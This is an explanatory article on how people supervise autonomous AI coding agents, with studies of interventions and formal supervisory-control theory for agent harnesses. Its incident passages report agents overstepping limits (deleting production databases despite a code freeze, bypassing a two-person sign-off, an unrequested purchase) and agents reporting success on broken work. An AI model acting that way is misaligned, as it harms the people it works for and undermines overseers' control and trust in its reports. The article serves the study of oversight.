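# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents: specifying what a supervising person does in chat-based work

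## What a person does for a model in chat

Human oversight of AI agents is the work people do to direct, check and limit software that acts on their behalf. This software is built around a language model, a program that produces text, and tools that let the model run commands, edit files or send messages. When a person is in the conversation, they oversee the agent mostly through ordinary messages, such as a request, a complaint or a "yes, go ahead". Many agents now also work at night or in the background with nobody reading along, so people must arrange any oversight beforehand. Most of the detailed evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, because coding tools keep records of their sessions. This evidence may not apply well to work such as correspondence or purchasing, which has no test suite and often can't be undone.

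### Agents, turns and the harness

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop to fulfil a goal and has tools for interacting with its environment. Software sends the model the task and searches the reply for tool calls. A tool call is a request for the software to carry out one action, such as running the tests or changing a file. If the action is sensitive, the software may first ask the user for permission. It then executes the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. The loop repeats until a reply from the model marks the task as complete.

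The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes it inputs, executes its tool calls and enforces limits. Some of these limits are blunt, such as the maximum step counts, cost ceilings and timeouts listed in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026). Others apply to single tools, which a developer can allow always, allow case by case or forbid. The harness can refuse a call whatever the model has written, whereas an instruction in the conversation works only if the model follows it.

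A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the person and the next. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that a turn always ends with a message to the user, after which control returns to the user. The harness adds the user's answer to the conversation record, and the next turn starts from there.

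Chat-based work with an agent has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the agent runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, with no person involved. In the outer loop, a person compares what the turn produced with what they wanted and writes the next message accordingly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session has about four turns, and each message from the person sets off around ten actions. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions. The percentages are approximate because a model classified the decisions, but they suggest that the person in the outer loop keeps control of the aim and leaves most single actions to the agent.

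The outer loop is a feedback loop. The person's messages depend on what the agent has just done, so nobody could have written them all in advance as one long instruction. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) wanted to rerun recorded coding sessions with new agents, and they point out that resending the user's old messages does not work. For example, a user may have objected because the first agent committed a change (saved it to the project's history) before it was ready. If the new agent does not do that, the objection refers to nothing. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 experienced developers supervising agents on their own projects, also describes supervision as connected loops.

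### Five control functions

A control function is a recurring way a supervisor changes what an agent does or what happens to its output. Five such functions make up most of the supervision people do in chat.

| Control function | What the supervisor does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Supplies or changes what counts as success | The standard of success |
| Correcting | Points out that the work falls short of a standard already set, and has it fixed | The reported gap between the work and that standard |
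| Gating | Decides whether a proposed action or output may take effect | Permission to act |
| Decomposing | Divides a task into units, orders them and says when each is finished | The unit of work |
| Recovering | Brings the work back to a usable state after a failure and decides where to resume or whether to stop | The state to resume from |

Many messages do none of this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in sessions collected from open-source developers, the most common specific purpose of a message was to understand existing code. A message can also serve two functions at once ("undo that, and this time leave the settings file alone"). Gating can also come after the action. Zhou and colleagues describe some harnesses that ask for approval beforehand, others that let the agent act and then hold the result for review, and others that halt only when they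 detect a sign of risk, such as an irreversible operation.

Steering and correcting are easy to confuse because both are often phrased as complaints. In a borderline case from Bolin's walk-through of Codex, the user has asked for an architecture diagram, the agent reports that it has added one, and the user replies: "That's not bad, but the diagram is missing the bike shed." The message is a correction if the bike shed is part of the architecture, because the diagram then falls short of the original request. It is steering if the user has only now decided that a bike shed would be good to have, because the request itself has changed. The difference matters for automating the reply, because a program can compare a diagram with a list of required parts but cannot notice the absence of a part that nobody had yet asked for.

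When Baumann and colleagues label single messages, their category "correction" covers both errors by the agent ("you changed the wrong file") and changes of mind by the user ("actually, let's do X instead"). Their count of corrections therefore doesn't measure how often agents get things wrong. They come closer to separating the two when they classify whole sessions, where they distinguish users who keep a stable goal but fuss over how the agent carries it out from users who change the goal. In one of their examples of the second group, the user first wanted a command hidden and then wanted it removed altogether.

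The message "revert the last change", which Baumann and colleagues list as an example of rejection, can serve either to correct or to recover. If the agent has turned a button green that should have stayed blue, and everything still runs, the message is a correction, and reverting is simply the quickest way to fix the color. If the last change stopped halfway through a database and the program no longer starts, the same message is a recovery, because it directs the agent to return to the last working state and continue from there. A program that corrects needs a standard and a way to measure the distance to it, whereas one that recovers needs saved states and a way to identify effects that restoring them won't undo, such as a sent email or a charged card.

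### A payment library, with somebody at the desk

In an invented example, the developer of a small web shop asks an agent at 6 p.m. to replace the shop's payment library by morning. The shop uses this ready-made code to connect to the company that processes its card payments, which is about to switch off the old version. The agent can change the shop's code, run its tests and use a test copy of the shop. Because it runs on the developer's own computer, it can technically reach the live shop and its database too.

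In the attended version, the developer stays. The developer's first message is "Replace the old payment library with the new one by tomorrow morning. Checkout and refunds must work as they do now" (*steering*). The agent reads the code and proposes to change everything in one go. The developer objects and writes, "Do checkout first. Start on refunds only when checkout passes its tests" (*decomposing*).

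Shortly before seven, the agent reports that checkout is finished and all tests pass. The developer opens the test shop, buys a mug with a Japanese test card, and writes, "The shop charges 50,000 yen for a 500-yen mug. Fix that" (*correcting*). The new library expresses amounts in each currency's smallest unit, such as cents for dollars. The yen has no smaller unit, but the agent's code still multiplies yen prices by a hundred, and the tests cover only dollars and euros.

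Next the agent asks to run a script on the live database that converts the stored orders to the new library's format. The person replies, "Not on the live database. You may run it on the test copy" (*gating*). On the test copy, the script fails halfway, leaving half of the orders in each format, and the test shop no longer starts. The person tells the agent, "Restore the test copy from the 6 p.m. backup and carry on from the finished checkout" (*recovering*).

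While the agent works on refunds, the developer remembers that the bookkeeper's software collects the day's payments at two every night and looks them up by the old library's transaction numbers. The developer writes, "Keep the old transaction numbers next to the new ones, bookkeeping needs them." This is *steering* again, since the request hadn't mentioned bookkeeping. Shortly before nine, the agent reports that everything is ready. The developer tries a purchase and a refund, calls the shop's owner, and writes, "Put it live." This is *gating*, and this time the developer approves the release.

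That makes seven messages in three hours. Only the opening request existed at six o'clock. It could have included the order of work, checkout before refunds, and also the ban on touching the live database, if the developer had thought of it. It could not have pointed out the yen error, because the error did not exist yet.

### The same job with nobody there

An unattended run is a run during which no person can be expected to answer. Whether a run is attended depends little on its length. A three-hour job is attended if a developer sits beside it and glances at the screen now and then, while a ten-minute job at 3 a.m. is unattended. A question delays an attended run by a minute, but at night it stops the work until morning unless the harness has some other way of settling it.

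Such runs are now common. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that wakes up five times a day and starts an agent on eight software projects. The agent sorts incoming reports, repairs failing builds and writes features that Holloran requested the night before. It submits each result as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval. Nobody supervises the agent while it runs, but Holloran reviews and merges the pull requests later. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. How people supervise this kind of work is harder to measure. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from its study of 400,000 sessions, though it noted that such use makes up a substantial share of activity.

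Suppose the developer of the web shop had sent the first message and gone home. The most obvious loss would be that nobody checked the result. All tests passed at seven o'clock, so the inner loop had nothing left to react to, and the error with the yen came to light only because a person bought a mug. Baumann and colleagues show a similar real exchange, in which the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature, still broken. When nobody checks, such errors spread. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 publicly documented incidents, cites an agent on the app-building service Lovable that wrote an access check backwards, letting in the people it should have kept out. The fault went out in more than 170 apps. Because the collection includes only failures that became public, it shows what can happen but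 not how often. Having a person present is not always enough, either. Another coding agent in the collection deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, and a person watching the screen could hardly have stopped it in time.

When the developer leaves, the agent also loses access to facts that nobody wrote down. For example, the shop's code doesn't mention the bookkeeper's nightly collection, and the developer left it out of the request because it hadn't come to mind. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, reports that agents working entirely on their own often fail to fill such gaps accurately. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Agents sometimes ask for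 what they need, for instance when a request is vague or a password is missing. But in the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and an agent is unlikely to ask about a bookkeeper if nothing it has seen mentions one.

Last, there is nobody entitled to decide. Putting the new library live affects other people's money, so the developer called the owner before saying yes. A program might predict very accurately that the owner would agree, but it would still not have the owner's agreement. Technical access is not permission either. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, an agent at Amazon, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. On a smaller scale, a journalist asked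 OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Similarly, the agent on the developer's computer can reach the live database, but nobody has given it permission to do so.

Wang and colleagues find that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between the points where a person is involved. As that amount grows, people tend to rely less on comments during the run and more on setting constraints beforehand or stopping the agent after unwanted behaviour has begun. Constraints are only as reliable as their enforcement. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database even though the founder had declared an explicit freeze on all changes, and evidently nothing in the harness prevented it.

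A supervisor program is software, either rule-based or using a model itself, that performs one or more control functions in place of a person. A very simple example is a harness rule that blocks every write to the live database, which the web shop's developer could set up in a few minutes at 6 p.m. A test purchase in every currency the shop accepts would take a little longer to set up and would catch the yen problem. It is much less clear what the developer could write down that evening about the bookkeeper, or on whose authority a program would put the new library live at 4 a.m. Which of the things a person does for a model in chat can be programmed in advance?

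## How supervision has been classified and measured

Engineers were classifying this kind of work decades before language models existed, for power plants and aircraft in which a computer makes continual small adjustments and a person oversees the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, call this supervisory control and define it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. In their report on a workshop of nine specialists, they conclude that such a system can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must remain able to set new subgoals. More recently, some researchers have adapted the older categories to coding agents, and others have counted what supervisors do in many thousands of recorded sessions.

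### From autopilots to coding agents

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists what the person does: plan, teach the computer by giving it commands, monitor it, discover when it fails or completes its task, intervene, and learn from experience. The framework is better known in a five-stage form that leaves out discovering failure or completion. In Plan, the supervisor works out what the system can do and sets the goals, constraints and strategy. In Teach, the supervisor translates the plan into commands, and in Monitor, watches the system execute them. In Intervene, the supervisor revises the commands or takes direct control. In Learn, the supervisor reviews the episode to plan better next time. A short loop leads from Intervene back to Teach, and a longer one goes through Learn to the next Plan.

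An autopilot holds the altitude that the pilot has set, whereas a coding agent also chooses how to reach its goal. Park and colleagues studied whether the five stages still describe supervision of coding agents. Their 19 participants had at least three years of experience and used coding agents regularly. In a 90-minute video call, each participant worked for about 40 minutes on a task from their own project while thinking aloud, then spent about half an hour diagramming how they supervise. The researchers derived a first set of stages from eight sessions, checked it against the other eleven, and then dropped one stage and added one loop.

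They ended up with seven stages. Plan now includes the initial part of Teach, because developers write the plan in ordinary language and the agent can act on it directly. Developers often revise the plan several times, with the agent's help, before they hand the work over. While the agent works, they either watch it (Monitor) or turn to something else (Wait), and some switch back and forth. While waiting, one participant planned the next task and another watched YouTube. Developers who see a fundamental problem while monitoring stop the agent and go back to Plan.

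When the agent has finished, the developer compares the result with what they wanted. The older framework includes this check in Monitor, but the participants treated it as a separate stage, Review, and usually made several passes, for instance running the tests first and then trying the feature by hand. The developer can repair a fault in two ways. In Teach, which now covers only corrective instructions, the developer writes a follow-up message, the agent resumes, and the developer reviews the work again. In Manual Fix, the developer changes the code personally and returns straight to Review. In the optional last stage, Update Assets, the developer writes lessons into instruction files or project documents that will guide the agent in later tasks, improving both the files and their own understanding.

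The participants saw Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, although the researchers told them they didn't have to follow it. The overlap between the two schemes is therefore weak evidence that the old stages still apply. The differences are more convincing, because nothing in Sheridan's framework would have prompted a developer to draw a stage for waiting.

Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyse 102 threads, with 12,912 comments, from three developer forums on Reddit between May and August 2026. In an initial sample of 30 threads they marked 1,114 relevant passages. Review accounted for 366 of these, Update Assets for 230, Plan for 204, Teach for 127, Wait for 74, Monitor for 73 and Manual Fix for 40. These counts are weak evidence of how developers divide their time, because they reflect what people find worth writing about and because the researchers had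 chosen threads that a model identified as having the most discussion of supervision.

At several stages, developers have to keep the agent's work in line with their intent, hold the code to a higher standard than merely working, and keep understanding code they didn't write. Keeping to the intent is a problem throughout. An agent may change the criteria as it works or add features outside the plan, and after several rounds of corrections it may be building on its own earlier assumptions. On quality, one developer complained of "lazy, sloppy, repetitive, and overly defensive code" despite good tests.

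Developers manage these demands with three strategies. Many put more effort into planning so that they have less to watch and correct later. They list what the agent must not do, name the files it may change and define what counts as finished, for example that a certain test passes and nothing outside a certain file has changed. Others share the supervision, typically with a second agent that reviews the work and sends back faults until it finds no more. Developers also turn instructions they keep repeating into something permanent, such as a file of past mistakes, an automatic code check or a hook, which is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as after every edit. One developer preferred hooks to written rules because a hook runs every time, while an agent can read a rule and then neglect it as the conversation grows.

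All of this evidence comes from people's own accounts. Park and colleagues did not measure whether more planning reduces later correction and leave that question to future studies.

### Before, during and after a run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, twelve of them at the researchers' own company. It distinguishes four forms of oversight. A priori control is what developers set up before they assign a task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. In co-planning, developer and agent draft a plan together and divide the task into separately testable pieces. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent and stepping in while it works, and post hoc review means checking and correcting the result. The interviewers asked about the time before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the four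 forms are in chronological order.

The participants talked most about review and rarely monitored agents in real time. The researchers suspect that co-planning made monitoring less necessary, because small tasks finish quickly and a developer can wait for the result. Waiting is no longer convenient in a long unattended run, because hours of work accumulate before anyone checks it.

Even the review was often superficial. Some participants assumed the agent's plan accurately described what it had done, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Others skimmed summaries, or trusted the agent because they didn't know the programming language. Participants looked more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The researchers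 regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of code, but a supervisor program that copied them would have missed the web shop's yen error.

Evidence from outside programming is scarcer. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 20 browser tasks each, such as finding a flight or searching for jobs. An agent proposed each click or entry, and the person could let it proceed, pause it or take over. On the ten tasks all participants shared, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person took 1.6. On tasks participants chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9.

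People intervened because the agent had made a mistake or was stuck in a loop, because it was acting against their preferences, or because a page was too difficult for it to operate, such as one with a captcha. The preferences category combines two situations that a supervisor program would have to treat differently. If the user asked for shoes under $100 and the agent ignores the limit, the user who steps in is correcting it. A user who asked only for toothpaste and steps in because the agent picked a brand they dislike is steering it, since the agent missed no instruction. Participants said they often left out such preferences until they saw the agent acting against them.

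Guo and colleagues also sorted the participants into four styles by how often, how much and how late they intervened, and whether they gave control back. *Takeover* users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. *Hands-on* users intervened often and alternated with the agent, while *hands-off* users let it do nearly everything. *Collaborative* users intervened selectively and somewhat earlier, and consistently handed control back. The study had only 20 participants and fixed the number of groups at four, so the styles describe these participants better than users in general.

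The researchers then trained models to predict, step by step, whether the person would intervene. The best model was right 85.3% of the time, the same as a program that never predicts an intervention, because people intervened at only about 15% of the steps in the test data. The model predicted about a fifth of the real interventions, and half of the interventions it predicted did not happen. Users gave better ratings to an agent that asked for help only at predicted moments, but only 16 people took part. On this evidence, such predictions are not yet a reliable guide to when a person would intervene.

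### How the schemes fit the five functions

The five control functions divide supervision by what the supervisor changes. The other schemes divide it mainly by when the work happens or why the person steps in, so they match the five functions only approximately.

| Control function | Sheridan | Park and colleagues | *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
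| Steering | Plan, Teach | Plan; Teach, when the message adds something left out | A priori control, co-planning | Preferences missing from the request |
| Correcting | Monitor, Intervene, Teach | Review, Teach | Post hoc review | Mistakes; stated requirements that the agent overlooked |
| Gating | Part of Intervene | Limits set in Plan; acceptance after Review | Deny lists in a priori control; acceptance after review | Stopping the agent before an unrecoverable mistake |
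| Decomposing | Plan | Plan | Co-planning | No counterpart |
| Recovering | Intervene | Stopping during Monitor and returning to Plan | Stopping the agent and restarting with a better prompt | Breaking a loop |
| Outside the five | Watching, learning | Monitor, Wait, Manual Fix, Update Assets | Watching | Doing steps that the agent can't |

None of these schemes has a separate stage for gating. Developers set limits before a run and accept or reject results after it, but clicking "allow" during a run may seem too minor to count as a stage. Recovering is also hard to find in these schemes. One interviewee in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* had given up on redirecting an agent that had gone astray, and would instead stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

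Several activities do not fit the five functions. Watching changes nothing by itself, but a person who isn't watching can't interrupt. A supervisor program likewise depends on which tool calls, files and results it receives, and how soon. Waiting is also part of supervision, though it hardly looks like it, because it involves deciding that the agent can manage alone for a while. During an unattended run, the person does little else.

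Maintaining one's own understanding of the work affects the supervisor rather than the agent. One developer in the Reddit threads periodically rewrote a risky function by hand, just to keep a mental map of the code. An interviewee in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* spent quite some time changing a font size because the agent had written the code. No program can understand the code for the supervisor, and a developer who returns in the morning to a finished project may still have to read it.

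Doing the work oneself changes the product without going through the agent, and is often quicker than explaining. A program that took over in this way would be a second worker that also needed supervision. Recording lessons affects only later tasks, but of the leftover activities it comes closest to writing a supervisor program. For example, a developer who adds a hook after making the same complaint three times has specified a small part of how to correct the agent.

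### Approvals, interruptions and pushback in numbers

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how often people used automatic approval and how often they interrupted Claude Code in interactive sessions. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750. These figures measure how often people turned off approval requests, not how often they approved individual requests. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

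Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Newcomers approve each action in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and they have had more time to change the default setting. They may also have differed from other users to begin with. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users could have trusted the agent more than others did from the start.

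The company also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common reasons, each with the control function that seems closest to it.

| Who stopped | Reason | Share | Nearest control function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Steering or correcting |
| Person | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Recovering |
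| Person | Had enough help to proceed alone | 7% | None |
| Person | Wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | None |
| Person | To change requirements | 5% | Steering |
| Claude | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Steering |
| Claude | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Correcting |
| Claude | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Steering |
| Claude | To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Gating, in part |
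| Claude | To get approval or confirmation | 11% | Gating |

Nearly half of the agent's stops concern what the person wants, and only about a tenth are plain requests for approval, so a better permission system alone would not remove most of its reasons for stopping. Because the two samples are equally large, the table can't show whether people or Claude stop the work more often.

Anthropic also studied the consequences of actions, using 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers run through its API. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls in a night would take about four irreversible actions. But the rate is an average over very different kinds of work, and an agent that writes to customers all night can undo much less of what it does. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering,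 and because the sample counts calls, not tasks, a long series of file edits has more weight than a short task with one irreversible message. Claude also judged each call in isolation and could not tell whether an action was part of a test.

In the same sample, about 73% of calls appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67% of calls) than for the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

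Baumann and colleagues have compiled SWE-chat, a public dataset of sessions. Its current version, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 user prompts. The developers had installed an open-source tool by Entire.io that stores each session with the code it produced, and had agreed to make the logs public. Other groups have used the data to build user simulators, which are models that write the messages a particular user would have written.

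Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, more often than Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, asked for clarification (roughly 3%). In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent had just finished its plan and asked to begin, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. In these cases, people were using the plan to decide whether the agent should proceed, before it had changed any code.

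Baumann and colleagues also grouped sessions by who wrote the code that the user kept. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of it, which they call vibe coding. In 33.9% both contributed, and in 25.0% the person wrote all of it. A program that searches code for known dangerous patterns found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 in joint work and 0.12 in code written by people alone.

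Users pushed back at about the same rate in all three modes, so the amount of complaint can't explain the gap between them. People who write part of the code may read the rest more carefully, or the three groups may work on different projects. Automated build scripts that refer to outside code by a label its owner can later move account for a third of all the problems. The figures therefore do not show that vibe coding is nearly four times as dangerous in every respect.

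### Why the two counts disagree

Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, people interrupt more often than agents ask for clarification. Baumann and colleagues call the low share of questions surprising but don't explain it.

The interruption rates are fairly close, at 5% to 9% of turns in one study and 3.5% to 5.2% in the other, depending on the coding mode. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from the questions, most likely because the studies define a question differently. Anthropic had Claude interpret why a turn had stopped, so a question in the agent's closing message ("Should I convert the old orders too?") would probably count. Baumann and colleagues illustrate their category with a tool that offers the user a set of options. If they counted only uses of that tool, they missed every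 question that the agent asked in ordinary prose. Agents used the tool 8,601 times, just under 4% of the number of user prompts, which is consistent with this narrower count. The broader count is the relevant one for an unattended run, because a question in prose also halts the work.

The users may also contribute to the difference. The most common type of user in SWE-chat gives precise technical instructions, which leave an agent less to ask about. A change in the agents over time is a weaker explanation, because the SWE-chat records begin in January 2026, around the end of the period Anthropic studied, and the rates stayed relatively stable until September.

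Labels made by a model add further uncertainty. Baumann and colleagues used a small model to detect pushback and tested it on 100 messages that two researchers had labelled. It assigned the right one of four categories to 67 messages and correctly distinguished pushback from everything else in 79. If all 21 errors were in the same direction, the measured share would be off by 21 percentage points. Errors usually cancel out in part, but the 46% is still a rough figure, and any split into corrections, rejections and failure reports is rougher. A larger model got 83 right but cost much more to run. Data on interruptions are more reliable because the session logs mark them. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying sessions, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could.

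SWE-chat's sessions come from early adopters who were willing to publish them, and about 16% come from Entire.io's own project. The high rate of pushback may partly reflect how demanding these users are. The dataset also lacks sessions in which the user threw everything away, because the tool publishes a log only when some work is kept. Success ratings average 73.2 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero. The missing sessions probably include many of the worst failures, so the dataset has the least evidence on cases where a supervisor would have had to recover the work or call it off.

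## What it takes to specify a control function

Counts of interruptions and complaints measure how often people step in, but nobody could build a supervisor program from them. That requires a definition that covers even what a person decides without thinking. The developer who typed "Not on the live database" had read the agent's request, recognised a danger, refused, left the agent free to continue and relied on their own right to decide. A specification has to state each of these separately.

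### Six entries

The table lists six items that any specification of a control function must include. The right-hand column gives them for a gate that the web shop's developer could set up before going home.

| Entry | Question | The database gate |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What does the supervisor see? | The command, the database it would change, and the time of that database's last backup |
| Trigger | When does it act? | Before any tool call that would write to a database |
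| Verdicts | Which answers can it return? | Allow, refuse, or hold for the developer |
| Effects | What does each verdict do to the run? | Allow: the harness executes the call. Refuse: the agent receives an error message and continues. Hold: the harness stores the call until morning and the agent turns to other work |
| Authority | In whose name does it decide? | The developer's, and only for the test copy |
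| Default | What happens if no verdict arrives? | After ten seconds, the harness refuses the call |

Authority and default are the easiest entries to forget, because a person in a chat supplies both just by being there. Authority limits the verdicts the gate can give. For example, the gate may hold a request to change the live database but never allow it. The default determines what happens to a call when the gate gives no verdict, such as when it crashes at 2 a.m. If the harness executes every call that the gate has not refused, a crash lets the agent change the live database. If the harness refuses calls that have no verdict, the developer loses at most a night's work.

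The same gate can be written as a state machine, a list of situations and of the events that lead from one to another:

- *Ready*: no script is running. A request to write to a database leads to *Checking*.
- *Checking*: if the target is the test copy and a backup from 6 p.m. or later exists, the gate allows the call, which leads to *Running*. If the backup is missing, the gate refuses. If the target is the live database, it holds the request. A refusal, a hold or ten seconds of silence leads back to *Ready*.
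- *Running*: if the script finishes, the gate returns to *Ready*. If the script fails, the next state is *Damaged*.
- *Damaged*: the gate refuses every write except restoring the backup, which leads back to *Ready*.

### Events that a supervisor can prevent

The gate can keep the script from starting, but it cannot keep a running script from failing. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys a theory built on this distinction. The theory covers systems that change through sudden events, such as machines in a factory or messages in a network. A supervisor can disable *controllable* events, but it cannot disable *uncontrollable* ones, such as a breakdown, or make any event happen. Formally, a supervisor is a function that takes the sequence of events so far and returns the set of events that may come next, which always includes every uncontrollable event.

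One of their examples is a machine with four events: start, finish, breakdown and repair. The conversion script similarly has *start*, *finish*, *fail* and *restore*. The harness can prevent *start* and *restore*, because both are tool calls, but not *finish* or *fail*. After a failure, the script could start again on the half-converted database unless something prevents it, whereas the machine can't start again until it is repaired.

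Let L be the set of all event sequences that can occur, K the set of sequences that the developer wants to permit, and K̄ the set of all beginnings of sequences in K. Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can hold the system to exactly the sequences in K̄ if and only if K is *controllable*:

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

In words, take any permitted beginning and add one uncontrollable event. If the result can occur, it must also be permitted.

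Suppose the developer demands that the script never fail. The sequence *start* is permitted, since the script has to run at some point. The sequence *start, fail* can occur but is not permitted, so no supervisor can enforce the demand. Ramadge and Wonham show that every K contains a largest controllable part, which is the least restrictive substitute that a supervisor can enforce. Here that part contains only the empty sequence, which means never starting the script.

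Suppose the developer requires that the script not start again after a failure until the agent has restored the backup. This rule permits both *finish* and *fail* after *start*. It forbids the sequence *start, fail, start*, and the gate can block the second *start*, so the condition holds.

A supervisor can satisfy this condition and still leave the run stuck. Ramadge and Wonham therefore mark certain states as completed tasks. If Lₘ is the set of sequences that end in such a state, the system is *nonblocking* when L = L̄ₘ, meaning that every sequence that can occur is the beginning of one that completes a task. In a supervised system, the same must hold for the sequences the supervisor allows. A gate that refused every write after a failure, including the restore, would be safe, but it would block after *start, fail*, and the developer would find the test shop still broken in the morning.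 This is why the *Damaged* state has an exception for the backup.

Two supervisors that never block on their own can also block together. If one rule forbids work on refunds until checkout passes its tests, and another forbids the checkout tests until refunds are ready, the agent can do neither. Software can search for such conflicts before the run. The search time grows only moderately with the number of states, but each independent yes-or-no condition doubles that number, so ten conditions produce 1,024 states.

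### Supervisory control around a language model

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies this theory to an agent's harness. The agent's own tool calls are controllable, but tool results, incidents and human decisions are not, because a supervisor cannot make a test pass or make the developer approve a release.

A Petri net can represent the state of a run. It is a diagram in which actions remove marks from some places and add marks to others. An approval is one such mark, and each release uses one up, so the number of releases can never exceed the number of approvals, whatever the agent writes. If a harness only recorded "approved: yes", an agent could use the same entry for a second release. A mark can also carry a fingerprint of the approved version, so that the agent can't use it to release a different one.

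The harness executes a proposed call only if it passes four checks. An interface must recognise it as one of the actions in the model, a validator must accept its arguments, the required marks must be present, and the supervisor must permit the action in the current state.

Gu and Zhu's main example resembles the web shop's last step, "Put it live". An agent prepares a software release, obtains approval and starts the rollout. An incident may freeze all releases at any moment. If a rollout goes live by itself once started, an incident just after the start leads to a forbidden release, so a safe supervisor could never permit a deployment. Rewording the rule would not fix this, because the fault is in the deployment mechanism. The remedy is to split the rollout into a step that makes the new version ready and a separate step that publishes it, which the supervisor can refuse.

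The safety proof covers every possible sequence of proposals, but only in the model. It carries over to the real system if the model starts from the real initial situation, every real step has the right counterpart in the model, the model counts every real hazard as forbidden, and no action or outside event bypasses the harness. According to Gu and Zhu, the interface is the most error-prone part in practice. If it represents a command that deletes the live database as one that deletes a test copy, the remaining checks apply to the wrong action.

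Refusals can also use up model calls, because the agent may try again after each one. In one of their examples, an agent can go straight to its goal or take a detour where it may propose a forbidden action. Suppose it proposes the detour half the time and, once there, proposes the forbidden action 99% of the time. By their formula, the most permissive safe supervisor would refuse 49.5 times per run on average, while a stricter one that refuses the detour would average one refusal. The calculation, but not the safety proof, assumes that refusals don't change what the agent proposes next. A real agent may adapt or give up.

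### What a monitor can enforce

A run may also violate a policy in ways that no single step reveals. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it just before it breaks a policy. These monitors have no information about the program's future steps or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies where every violation occurs at a definite point in a single run and later steps cannot repair it.

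His example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. It permits everything until the program first reads a file, and after that it halts the program at any attempt to send. Ordinary access control works the same way. But no such monitor can enforce the policy that nobody waits forever for a resource, because the resource might still become available. Setting a maximum waiting time makes the policy enforceable. Similarly, a monitor would never have a definite moment to intervene under the rule "refunds must eventually work", but it could intervene at 6 a.m. if the rule were "refunds must pass their tests by 6 a.m."

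Information leaks are harder to detect because a single run doesn't show what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and whether a message reveals the secret depends partly on that. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on sending after reading, but this also blocks many harmless messages.

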